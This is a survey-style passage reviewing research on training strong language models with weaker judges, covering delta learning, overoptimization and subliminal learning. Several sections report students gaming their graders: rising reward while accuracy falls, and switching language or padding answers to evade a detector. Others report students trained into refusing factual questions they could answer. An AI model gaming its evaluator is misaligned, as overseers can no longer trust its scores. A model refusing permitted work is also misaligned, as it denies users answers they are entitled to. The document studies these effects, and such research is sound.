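In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents work on training a strong student with a weaker judge. The judge had 0.5 billion parameters, the student had 4 billion, and the data were chat preferences. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6, which shared their findings and code, reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked a combined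 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing.

Several of the agents' methods rely heavily on what the student has already learned. One, with a PGR of 0.75, keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit the student's internal grouping of the data. Another, with a PGR of 0.93, searches the student's activations for a direction that behaves consistently when the two answers swap places. The search doesn't determine which end of that direction means "better", so the method picks the end that matches most of the judge's labels. It then gives little weight to examples where the judge's label conflicts with that direction.

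The agents had help that a developer with only a weak judge would lack. They could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that calculated the PGR from the correct labels and returned it. They also found shortcuts. In mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and in coding they could group solutions by the model that wrote them and learn which groups were more often correct. Wen and colleagues therefore used only the chat preferences for the search. They then tested two of the resulting methods on mathematics and code, and the best one worked on both.

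One method estimates how often the judge errs on each kind of example and combines that estimate with the student's own initial preferences. It had a PGR of 0.78, but with Claude Sonnet 4.0 on Anthropic's production training system it improved results by only 0.5 points, which could be chance. The researchers think the model's initial preferences on that data were too weak to correct the labels, and suspect that a better way of asking for them would help.

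### When students beat their judges

The student's existing knowledge seems to matter more than the judge's skill. In Uzunoğlu and colleagues' mathematics test, the judge solved 4 percent of competition problems. Training on the judge's unfiltered answers raised the score of a student with 8 billion parameters from 18.9 to 26.0 percent, close to the 27.4 percent it reached when trained on correct answers. When Wen and colleagues tried another of the agents' methods on new tasks, it worked for mathematics but not for code, where the student's guesses before training were much weaker.

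The judge also needs some familiarity with the material. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) had a judge trained on ordinary photographs label distorted ones. The student ended up worse than its judge for 11 of 19 kinds of distortion. In a test on preferences, a judge trained on helpfulness labelled pairs about harmlessness, and the student did better than its judge. With GPT-4o as the grader, the student's win rate was 61.4 percent, compared with 59.8 for the judge and 67.0 for a student trained on correct labels.

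Using three judges raised the student's win rate to 64.0. Jeon and colleagues' method starts with examples that all the judges agree on, then lets the student learn how much weight to give each judge. In their image tests, the student usually gave the most weight to the most accurate judge without seeing any correct labels. The judges differed only in their random starting points, so these tests don't show what happens when every judge has the same bias.

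The kind of error the judge makes may be the most important condition, and these experiments vary it least. Most of the judges learned from the reference standard's own labels and erred because they were small. A judge in commercial use is more likely to be a capable model following instructions, with consistent preferences of its own. Burns and colleagues raise a related worry about their own setup. Their students may not have already learned how a small model errs, which would make its errors hard to copy. Future models will have been trained on a great deal of human writing, and may more easily copy the mistakes of people, or of a judge that has learned to judge as people do.

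## Learning from differences between answers, and overshooting them

A student can pick the better of two answers more often than its judge does. It can also learn to write better answers than any in its training data, because a preference label gives it a direction to move in rather than an answer to copy.

A student that imitates an answer has nothing left to learn from it once it can write that answer, so imitating weak answers makes a strong student worse. Preference training with the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so whatever the answers have in common cancels out. Suppose both answers explain a tax rule badly, but only the preferred one checks its arithmetic. Training on that pair rewards the checking, so a student that already explains tax rules well can learn to check its arithmetic without learning to explain the rules badly.

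### Weak answers that improve a stronger student

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) call this delta learning, after the difference in quality between the two answers. They tested it on Tülu 3, an open recipe for turning a Llama model into an assistant. In its preference stage, strong models answer about 270,000 prompts and GPT-4o scores the answers. A student with 8 billion parameters then learns to prefer the highest-scoring answer to each prompt over a lower-scoring one.

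Geng and colleagues kept the student and the prompts but replaced the answers and the labels. A Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters wrote every picked answer, and one with 1.5 billion wrote every rejected answer. The researchers labelled the larger model's answer as better without having a judge compare the two.

| Model | Average score on 11 tests |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which wrote the rejected answers | 45.8 |
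| Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote the picked answers | 57.5 |
| Student before preference training | 57.2 |
| Student after learning to prefer 3B answers to 1.5B answers | 63.4 |
| Student after the original recipe with GPT-4o | 63.0 |

The student gained six points by training on answers no better than its own, and matched a recipe whose GPT-4o labels cost about $10,000. Even answers from the 1.5B model, paired with answers from a 0.5B model, raised its score to 59.3.

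In an earlier experiment, the researchers filtered a set of answer pairs to remove every answer written by a model about as strong as the models they were training, or stronger. Training an 8B Llama model to imitate the preferred answers lowered its average on eight tests from 63.9 to 56.1, while preference training on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, students generally improved more when the gap in quality between answers was larger, up to about half a point on GPT-4o's five-point scale. But a student got worse when it learned to prefer answers from a 72B model to answers from a 32B or 14B model. The probability of both answers fell during that training, so Geng and colleagues suspect that the student was unlearning good behaviour that the rejected answers also contained.

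Geng and colleagues also had GPT-4o relabel the pairs from the 3B and 1.5B models. Its labels matched the size-based ones 80.5 percent of the time, and the student trained on them had nearly the same average score, 62.9. But on one set of prompts, this student's answers were about 200 characters longer than those of the student trained on size-based labels. Both students learned from the same answers, so the labels probably caused the difference. Geng and colleagues attribute it to GPT-4o's preference for longer answers. The size-based labels may also have contributed by favoring shorter answers, since the 3B model's answers were about 9 percent shorter than the 1.5B model's.

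A difference between two models can include traits that nobody meant to reward. On tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), the 3B Qwen model scored 57.6 and the 1.5B model scored 71.1. After the student learned to prefer the 3B model's answers, its resistance score fell from 90.1 to 74.7. The GPT-4o recipe also lowered the student's score, to 79.1, so the prompts the two recipes share probably explain much of the drop. Geng and colleagues think the difference between the two Qwen models explains some of the rest.

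### Why the difference can point the right way

Geng and colleagues prove that delta learning can work in logistic regression, where a model is a direction θ in d-dimensional space. The plane perpendicular to θ separates the inputs the model answers yes to from those it answers no to. Another direction, θ*, determines the correct answers in the same way. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, a model's error rate is the angle between θ and θ* divided by 180 degrees, so a model that is right 80 percent of the time is 36 degrees from θ*.

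Two teachers answer each input, and the student learns to prefer the answers of the better teacher, θ_c, to those of the worse one, θ_r. The student changes only where the teachers disagree, and there it moves towards the better teacher's answer. When θ_c and θ_r are both scaled to length 1, the average update points along θ_c − θ_r.

Let α_c, α_r and α₀ be the cosines of the angles that the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student make with θ*. The part of the update that points along θ* is α_c − α_r. It is positive whenever the better teacher is the more accurate of the two, even if the student is more accurate than both. The rest of the update is error, and the student at first improves if

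(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ · s

where s is the overlap between the student's existing error and the error in the update. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular and s is close to zero. Take a student that is right 80 percent of the time and teachers that are right 70 and 60 percent of the time. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90 percent of randomly chosen teacher pairs of this kind satisfy the condition.

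The proof assumes that the inputs are normally distributed and that the correct rule is a single direction. The claim about most teacher pairs also assumes that the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's, which is doubtful for language models trained on much of the same text.

The student must also stop training in time. If all the errors in the example are exactly perpendicular, the student can reach at most about 80.2 percent accuracy. If training never stopped, θ_c − θ_r would eventually outweigh everything the student knew at the start, and its accuracy would fall to 57 percent. The theorem therefore shows why two weak teachers can help a stronger student, but it doesn't explain a gain of six points. The language model probably already had abilities that the training brought out.

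### From three headings to eighty-one

Preference training can also make a stylistic habit stronger than it is in either answer of a training pair. Geng and colleagues took a 3B Llama model that averaged 5.9 bold section headings per answer and trained it on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two. Afterwards the model averaged 81.1 headings per answer, and in some answers it made nearly every word a heading.

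Control experiments show that the difference between the answers caused the overshoot. When the model was trained to imitate the three-heading answers, its average number of headings fell to 4.4. It fell to 1.1 when the two-heading answers were preferred, and barely changed, at 6.1, when both answers had three headings. The preference loss keeps falling as the model favors the preferred answer more strongly over the other, and it doesn't set three headings as a limit.

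Every label in this experiment favoured more headings. Most biases in judges are weaker, but a low penalty (β) for moving away from the starting model magnifies them. If a judge prefers the longer of two otherwise equal answers 55 percent of the time, the longer one's reward is about 0.2 points higher. A student that starts out equally likely to give either answer then gives the longer one 73 percent of the time at β = 0.2 and 98 percent at β = 0.05.

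With only two answers to choose from, the student can't write anything longer than the longer one. Real students can. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the starting model's answers average 300 words, that their lengths follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100 words, and that the reward rises by 0.2 points for every extra 100 words. The average length then grows by

(reward per word) × (variance of length) / β = 0.002 × 10,000 / β

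which is 100 words at β = 0.2 and 400 words at β = 0.05. The second student averages 700 words, more than the starting model almost ever wrote. A reward model might stop rewarding length well before that point, but only if its training data included answers that were too long.

### When the score rises and quality falls

*Overoptimization* is training that keeps raising the judge's score while quality by the reference standard falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it at OpenAI using a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on the large one's labels, then trained GPT-3 models to score highly on the smaller ones. The scores from the smaller reward models kept rising, while the score from the large one rose and then fell.

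For reinforcement learning, the large model's score followed the curve

d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the student and its starting model, and a and b depend on the smaller reward model. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at d = exp(a/b). A student that moves about 2.7 times as far as the best distance has therefore lost everything it gained.

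Larger reward models and more labels led to higher peaks. The student's size mattered little, as models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance.

Random errors alone wouldn't produce this fall. Gao and colleagues consider a score that is the sum of true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed. Each extra point of score then brings on average

(variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

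points of true quality. If the variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real, and more optimization still helps. A fall requires a different pattern of errors, such as errors that grow as the student moves away from the answers the reward model learned from.

Training without a reward model doesn't avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to direct preference optimization and similar methods, using GPT-4's comparisons to measure quality. Smaller student models exaggerated answer length more than larger ones did.

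More labels help, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* repeats the OpenAI experiment with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard. The student's gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. If K isn't the limit, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by only about a quarter. The distance that a student can usefully move also grows only with the logarithm of M.

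Both sets of reward-model experiments used the model that supplied the labels as the standard for judging the student. They therefore measure how well the student learns its labeller's preferences, but not the labeller's own faults, which more labels would not correct.

### How far and how fast scores part from correctness

Maths problems have known answers, so researchers can compare a judge's scores with the truth throughout training. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answer school maths problems and judge its own answers. Zhou then trained the model to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94 percent of the answers, up from 72 percent, but only 20 percent were correct, compared with 21 percent at the start. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by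 3 points and the judge's acceptance rate did not rise significantly more than that.

The gap was so large partly because Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning first. With reasoning, the model started at 84 percent accuracy on a related set of problems, and the gap after training was 9 points. A judge can only overrate wrong answers, so the gap between its acceptance rate and the true accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. The gap can therefore be largest on tasks that the student usually fails.

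Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, kept the judge separate and unchanged while training the student by reinforcement learning. The table shows results for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student that answered 33 percent of new problems correctly before training. The last column gives the number of training steps until the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers rose halfway from its starting value to 100 percent.

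| Judge | Answers accepted at start (%) | Answers accepted at step 150 (%) | Answers correct at step 150 (%) | Steps to halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 62 | 100 | 2 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68 | 100 | 9 | 19 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60 | 91 | 11 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57 | 91 | 25 | 26 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59 | 94 | 21 | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60 | 88 | 30 | 44 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47 | 58 | 33 | 192 |

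Each step used 64 answers, so the two smallest judges reached the halfway point after only about 1,200 answers. The 192-step figure for the largest Qwen judge is an estimate because three of its four runs ended before the halfway point.

Accuracy stayed flat under the best judge, but the judge may not be the cause. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, this small student still stayed at about 32 percent, although a student with 1.5 billion parameters gained 5 points. The steep falls under weak judges are stronger evidence that the judge affected accuracy, because there was no such fall when the rewards were correct. The experiments had no penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the judges gave one-word verdicts without reasoning, so commercial training may go wrong more slowly.

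Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, saw the same pattern in larger models at Google DeepMind. They trained a student model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve 67 percent of the problems. The student started slightly below that level and peaked at 73 percent, then began to exploit the judge's errors, and its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. When the rewards were based on the answer key instead, the student reached 77 percent.

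The student began to exploit the judge sooner when the judge compared two solutions than when it graded them one at a time, because the judge's choices depended on things other than correctness. Preference labels may therefore be riskier than single grades for tasks with right answers.

### What stronger judges, penalties and early stopping achieve

In Wang's experiments, a larger judge from the same family always ended up accepting a smaller share of the wrong answers it could have rejected. Size predicted this poorly across families: late in training, judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters had moved anywhere from 37 to 85 percent of the way to accepting every wrong answer. Across all 12 combinations of judge and student, judges that were better at separating right answers from wrong ones beforehand tended to move less (rank correlation −0.69).

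A stronger judge may miss the same errors as a weaker one. Zhou tested the self-judging 4B student's answers on a 14B judge from the same family that wasn't used in training. The larger judge accepted 57 percent of the student's wrong answers from before training and 77 percent from after. Requiring three judges from different families to agree didn't solve the problem either. When Zhou trained a student against all three, the share of its wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41 to 73 percent.

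When told to check the student's solution by recomputing it, the 4B judge accepted 72 percent of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before assessing the student's, it accepted about 1 percent. This method requires a judge that can solve the problem. On programming tasks, answering first helped an 8B judge but made a 1.7B judge slightly worse.

It also requires answers that the judge can match exactly, which questions of value rarely have. Gupta and Joshi point out that a better judge applies the criteria more accurately but can't correct them. For example, if developers ask for answers that sound confident, even a flawless judge will reward answers for sounding confident.

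Penalties have limited effects. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty for moving away from the starting model worked like early stopping. The student stopped sooner, but it did no better at any given distance from the starting model. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. For methods without a reward model, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that a length penalty changed how quality varied with distance, but did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

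Early stopping can preserve most of the gain if the developer knows when quality peaks. The judge's score keeps rising after the peak, so the developer needs labels from the reference standard to find it. If accuracy is about 73 percent and two versions of a student answer separate sets of questions, detecting a fall of two percentage points between them takes roughly 4,000 labelled answers from each.

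Kenton and colleagues tried to make it matter less when training stops by teaching the student to debate. One copy solves the problem, another criticizes the solution, and the judge reads both before deciding. The solver's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic receives the rest. Accuracy peaked at 75 percent and stayed near that level for much longer than without the critic. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words because longer ones let the critic win by exploiting the judge's preference for length. They caution that a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones in debates about values, where there is no objective answer.

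## Which verdicts carry over to new questions

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested which of a judge's verdicts affect a student beyond the training questions. In 814 training runs, they found that a verdict on a single answer affects little besides that answer, but several similar verdicts on one kind of question can change how a student treats every question of that kind.

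### Teaching a student when to answer

The students were a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. They answered short factual questions from memory or replied "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not. "I don't know" always scored 0.5, so answering had a higher expected score only when the chance of acceptance was above one half. Each student trained on 750 questions, with a penalty for moving away from its starting model, and was then given about 750 new ones.

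Some students were graded against an answer key. Others were graded by one of five open judges, each roughly the student's size, that was given only the question and the student's answer. One of these small judges was also tested in a version that was given the correct answer, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 served as a much stronger judge. The researchers also built graders and placed their errors by hand.

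Each small judge outputs the probability that an answer is correct. At the default threshold of 0.5, the judge based on Qwen3.5 9B accepted 70 to 80 percent of the untrained students' answers, many of them wrong, and its students learned to answer nearly everything. Yue and Vance therefore raised each judge's threshold until it accepted only 50 or 35 percent of the answers. They also used a *key-matched* threshold, at which a judge accepts as many answers as the answer key does.

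A judge that accepts fewer answers than are right must reject some right ones. Llama correctly answered 83 percent of the questions about well-known people and places taken from the PopQA dataset. A judge that accepts 35 percent of all its answers must therefore reject at least 58 percent of the right ones (1 − 0.35/0.83). At this setting, the Qwen judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave the answer a 0.96 probability of being correct, below its threshold of 0.98.

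### Verdicts on single answers stay with their questions

One of the built graders used a hash (a formula that turns text into an effectively random number) to select a fixed 35 percent of wrong answers to accept. After its student was trained, the grader accepted 83 to 85 percent of the student's wrong answers to the training questions, because the student had memorized wrong answers that the grader accepted. On new questions it accepted 35 to 36 percent, as expected by chance. The pattern was nearly the same with real judges. On training questions, a judge accepted its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points.

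A lenient judge still leads to more wrong answers, because the model trained with it never learns to abstain. On new PopQA questions, Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 after training with the Qwen judge at its default threshold, compared with 11 after training with the answer key.

Correct verdicts hardly carry over to new questions either. A grader that knows the answers might teach a student which of its own answers to trust, so Yue and Vance compared the trained students with a rule that needs no training. Under this rule, the untrained student answers each question 32 times and abstains on the questions where the fewest samples agree. It abstains as often as the trained student does. Yue and Vance scored both by the training reward, recalculated with the correct answers and scaled to 100. Students trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below the rule. Those trained by Sonnet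 scored 0.3 points above it, and those trained by the judge that saw the correct answers scored 1.0 above it, but chance could explain both of these gains.

An answer-by-answer comparison shows a small positive effect. Per 100 new questions, students of these three graders turned 1.5 to 2.0 wrong answers into right ones and 1.1 to 1.5 right answers into wrong ones. Students rewarded for their own majority answers, who received no outside knowledge, corrected 0.8 answers and spoiled 1.1. Compared with those students, the graders' knowledge added between 0.4 and 1.2 right answers per 100 questions.

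Training did help in other ways. Training with the answer key raised Qwen's score on PopQA from 65.3 to 71.4. But nearly all of the gain came from abstaining when unsure, which the untrained student could already do if its answers were counted over 32 samples. Training taught it to do so in a single attempt. Yue and Vance argue that this is because a reward can only select among answers the student already gives, and the grader isn't available for new questions.

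The figure of one in a hundred probably depends on the training setup. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained the same two models, plus a third, using a judge that saw the correct answers. Accuracy on new facts rose by about 10 points on average, and Llama went from 30 to 46 percent on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. They used 5,000 to 10,000 training questions instead of 750, weighted the penalty for moving away from the original model at 0.001 instead of 0.2, and gave no reward for "I don't know". Majority voting over 32 samples improved accuracy only a little, so voting alone can't account for the gains from training. Still, the untrained models could usually produce the facts that training brought out when given 256 attempts at a question. Training with the judge seems to have made the models' existing knowledge easier to retrieve, rather than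 adding to it.

A weak penalty is risky with a poor judge. When Yue and Vance removed the penalty and used the lenient Qwen judge, Llama's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 75 to 39 percent.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports the result about abstention. When models were trained to abstain, 84.3 percent of the questions they dropped were ones they had previously got wrong, compared with 84.6 percent for untrained models that abstained whenever their sampled answers differed too much in meaning. But training for accuracy alone raised the share of new questions answered correctly by 2.4 to 5.9 points, again more than one point.

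### Twelve verdicts on the capitals of former states

Yue and Vance noticed that judges often rejected correct answers about former states. They then wrote questions asking for the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of which appeared in training. Before training, Llama knew 187 of the former-state capitals and all 65 present-day capitals.

After training with the Qwen judge at its strictest setting, Llama replied "I don't know" to 98 percent of the questions about former states' capitals that it could answer before training, and to 1 percent of those about present-day capitals. It originally named Rome as the capital of the Roman Empire in all 32 samples, but all six trained versions declined to answer. With the other three judges, Llama refused to answer 89 to 94 percent of the former-state questions. The Qwen student refused 53 to 82 percent, depending on the judge.

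The judges' strictness explains part of this loss. When the researchers used the answer key and added random rejections until students abstained equally often, Llama refused 50 percent of the questions about capitals of former states and Qwen refused 19 percent. The rest depended on which answers the judges rejected. Seventeen of the 750 training questions asked about such capitals. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers.

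To test whether the twelve verdicts caused the loss, Yue and Vance copied the Qwen judge's rejections at the key-matched threshold into a fixed list and changed only the entries for those twelve answers. Llama refused 5 percent of the unseen former-state capitals it knew when all twelve were marked as accepted (0 to 13 percent across three runs), and 90 percent when all twelve were marked as rejected (79 to 100 percent across three runs).

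They repeated the test with a copy of a much stricter judge, based on a Mistral model. The table gives the percentage of known former-state capitals that students refused.

| Right training answers rejected, out of 12 | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 15 |
| 4 | 85 | 41 |
| 8 | 91 | 81 |
| 12 | 97 | 76 |

The reward may partly explain the seemingly disproportionate jump at four rejections. If the grader rejects four of the twelve right answers and all five wrong ones, a student that answers all 17 questions earns an average of 8/17, or about 0.47, per question, slightly less than the 0.5 it would get for abstaining. This can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen faced the same choice and reacted less. Yue and Vance also tried to predict the differences between judges from expected reward alone, and failed.

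The students distinguished between former and present-day states more sharply than their judges did. A judge based on OLMo rejected 84 percent of Llama's right answers about former states and 46 percent of those about present-day states. The Llama student it trained refused 89 percent and 5 percent, respectively. Llama students refused 62 to 95 percent even of the former-state answers that their own judges would have accepted. The judge's tendency to reject former-state answers more often had become almost a rule in the student, much as optimization amplifies a slight preference for length. On present-day capitals, the student did better than its judge because it didn't copy most of the judge's mistakes.

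Training mostly changed when the students answered, and they could still name most of the capitals they had refused to give. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know" to force an answer, Llama was right on 95 percent of the former-state capitals it had refused, and Qwen on 90 percent. Across all new questions, forced answers from students of the strict Qwen judge were only 1.8 points less accurate than the untrained students' answers.

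The students may have learned to avoid more than former states, since they also refused many questions about the capitals of little-known places that exist today. Students of the strict judges also often refused questions of the form "In what country is X?". They refused 83 percent of new questions of this kind that Llama had reliably answered correctly, compared with 42 percent after equally strict random rejections and 3 percent after training with the answer key. At the key-matched threshold, the judges' students refused no more of these questions than random rejections would explain.

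### The student must be able to recognize the pattern

The theory of label noise predicts that a student model will learn systematic errors and average out random ones. Yue and Vance tested this by measuring how much of each grader's effect on the training questions reappeared on new questions.

| Pattern in the grader's errors | Share of the effect that carried over (%) |
|---|---|
| Accepts wrong answers selected by a hash | 1 |
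| Rejects right answers on a random half of every question type | 4 |
| Accepts wrong answers that other judges mostly reject | 9 |
| Rejects right answers as a strict judge does | 17–27 |
| Accepts long wrong answers | 67 |
| Rejects right answers mainly on eight question types | 77–87 |

The second and last rows are the most direct comparison. In both, the grader rejected right answers far more often on one group of questions than on the others, but only in the last row could the student identify which group a new question belonged to from the question itself.

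Length carries over because a student can write a long answer to any question. A grader that accepted long wrong answers made its students' answers to new questions longer in all eight runs. The OLMo judge also encouraged length, and its student, Llama, benefited. Llama's answers to Natural Questions became full sentences, about twice as long as before. Of the questions it had previously got wrong and still attempted, it now got about a third right. The researchers read 14 of these newly correct answers. Most corrected a year or a place, though the marking was generous for a few.

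Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, seem to have found the opposite. They trained small models on arithmetic with deliberately faulty graders. Systematically rejecting right answers only delayed learning, while systematically accepting wrong ones could halt or reverse it. But their students could avoid the rejections by changing how they wrote. When a grader rejected every answer in English, the Qwen student switched to Chinese, and the OLMo student added repetitive English words that got past the language detector. In Yue and Vance's setting, a student couldn't change which country a question was about, so it could avoid rejection only by answering "I don't know". Egashira and colleagues note that if a grader rejects everything in one domain, a student can learn nothing useful there.

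The results on wrong answers follow the same pattern. Gupta and Joshi call a wrongly accepted answer exploitable if the student can produce its trigger (the feature that got it accepted) often enough for training to reinforce it. A keyword or a long sentence can be used in answers to any question, whereas a particular wrong date fits only one.

### Why ordinary measurements miss the loss

The table shows how Llama did on new PopQA questions after training with different graders. Before training it scored 80.7.

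| Grader | Score | "I don't know" (%) | Wrong answers (%) | Known former-state capitals refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 83.7 | 10 | 11 | 2 |
| Sonnet | 84.2 | 7 | 12 | 0 |
| Judge that saw the correct answers | 85.9 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Student's own majority answers | 82.9 | 20 | 7 | 11 |
| Qwen judge, default threshold | 81.7 | 1 | 18 | 0 |
| Qwen judge, key-matched | 81.0 | 26 | 6 | 42 |
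| Qwen judge, accepting 50% | 74.3 | 48 | 2 | 88 |
| Qwen judge, accepting 35% | 69.0 | 61 | <1 | 98 |

A developer who can only use the small judge might well choose the key-matched threshold, which gives a third as many wrong answers as the default and almost the same score. But at that threshold the student would already refuse to name 42 percent of the former-state capitals it knew, though individual runs ranged from 10 to 68 percent.

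A developer can't detect the problem from the overall abstention rate, because a biased judge mostly moves refusals from some kinds of question to others. Students of the strictest judges withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, and students with equally strict random rejections withheld 26.6. In the experiment with the twelve verdicts at the key-matched threshold, the students that refused 90 percent of the questions about former-state capitals abstained on 6 percent of new PopQA questions, while those that kept answering nearly all of the capital questions abstained on 8 percent. The first group scored 2.6 points lower, but a developer could not tell from that drop which kinds of question were affected.

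### A vote of five judges

Combining judges did not prevent the loss. Yue and Vance formed a panel of all five small judges, which accepted an answer if at least three of them did, and set its strictness so that it accepted 35 percent of answers. The panel was better than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 right training answers about former states. Its students refused to name 85 percent (Qwen) and 95 percent (Llama) of the unseen capitals they knew.

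The judges tended to reject the same correct answers. When one judge rejected a correct PopQA answer, at least two of the three others also rejected it 76 to 88 percent of the time. Such overlap is common. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. More accurate judges may not solve the problem, since Hossain and colleagues found even stronger dependence among accurate frontier models, including models from different companies.

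A more lenient panel might do less damage. At a looser setting, the five judges together rejected only two to four of the twelve answers. Single judges that accepted as many wrong answers rejected more of the twelve. However, Yue and Vance did not train students with the looser panel.

### When the answer key is the problem

An answer key can also mark right answers wrong, for instance when it lists only a few ways of writing them. On Natural Questions, the key in Yue and Vance's experiments rejected 37 to 39 percent of right answers, compared with 4 to 13 percent on the other two datasets. These rejections occurred on all kinds of question, so the students learned to refuse in general. Llama abstained on 70 percent of new questions and scored 59.8, down from 61.1 before training.

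Four of the six Qwen runs with this key ended with the student answering "I don't know" to every question. When that reply was blocked, these students were right 4 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the untrained student, so they had lost knowledge as well as learned to refuse. Yang and colleagues also got weaker results from strict matching on this dataset. Llama gained 2 points when they required an exact match and 16 when they used a judge that saw the correct answer.

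### Rewarding the student's own majority answer

If a grader's knowledge adds so little, a student may not need it. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained student. If at least 20 agreed, that answer was rewarded as correct, whether or not it was true. Otherwise only "I don't know" earned a reward. This took 24,000 short answers and no labels, whereas a run with a judge can require about 30,000 verdicts.

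Across three datasets, the two students scored 0.2 points lower when trained on these majority answers than when trained on the answer key, with a margin of error of about one point. Qwen refused to name 9 percent of the former-state capitals it had known, and Llama refused to name 11 percent. None of the 18 runs ended in complete refusal.

The method fails when a student is confidently wrong. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, when 20 to 25 of Qwen's samples agreed on an answer, that answer was right only 47 percent of the time. Rewarding these answers taught the student to guess, and it scored 3.4 points below the student trained with the answer key. Requiring 27 matching samples closed the gap in two earlier runs, but a developer needs labelled answers to choose that threshold, and 100 labels gave only a rough estimate.

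Students of better judges still scored higher. Compared with students trained on their own majority answers, Sonnet's students scored 2.0 points higher, and students of the judge that saw the correct answers scored 3.1 points higher. Students of a small judge that didn't see the correct answers had no such advantage to offset their losses in some categories.

### From accepted answers to preferred ones

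These judges accepted or rejected single answers instead of comparing pairs, which could matter a great deal. If a judge doubts every answer about former states, the doubt lowers both scores in a pair equally and doesn't change which one the judge prefers. But if one answer names a capital and the other declines to, the judge might prefer the refusal. A developer who trains on such pairs could plausibly lose a category in the same way, though Yue and Vance did not train on pairs.

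To move beyond factual questions, the researchers had the untrained students respond to 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests. If judges had rejected good answers to one category of harmless request, training might have taught students to refuse that whole category. The two judges' mistaken rejections did not cluster in any category, so the researchers had nothing to test and trained no students. It is still unknown whether a judge's excessive caution about a topic spreads the way its doubts about former states do.

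The size of the effect in larger models is also unknown. In 446 further runs with three smaller students, judges' rejections carried over more weakly than in the two main students.

### Checking by kind of question

Yue and Vance recommend counting rejections before training and refusals afterwards. Together with their test of forced answers, this gives a short procedure:

1. Sample the untrained student 32 times on each training question and keep the answers that at least 31 samples agree on. For Llama, 92 percent of these were right, so the step needs no labels.
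2. Score these answers with the judge at the threshold planned for training, and count the rejections for each kind of question. The student will probably stop answering a kind that the judge mostly rejects.
3. After training, ask new questions of each kind and count refusals among those the student answered correctly before.
4. Where refusals are common, block "I don't know" and see whether the right answers return.

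Each kind of question must be narrow enough that its average doesn't hide exceptions. The strict judges rejected only 18 percent of Llama's reliable right answers to training questions about capitals, because most of those questions concerned familiar countries. That average hid a higher rejection rate for questions about former states. The count before training is also only a rough guide to later refusals. For Llama, the rank correlation between the two was 0.65 at the strictest threshold and 0.14 at the key-matched one, where the count after training is the safer check.

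## Traits passed on through unrelated material

A person can recognize patterns such as long answers and questions about former states, but labels may also contain patterns that no reader would notice and that a student model can still learn from. In *subliminal learning*, a student acquires a trait from training material that has no visible connection to it. Researchers first found this in student models trained to imitate another model's text, and have since asked whether a judge's labels alone can also pass on traits.

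### Owls and number sequences

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the original model to imitate the remaining sequences. This student never saw the word "owl" in training, but it favoured owls when asked about animals.

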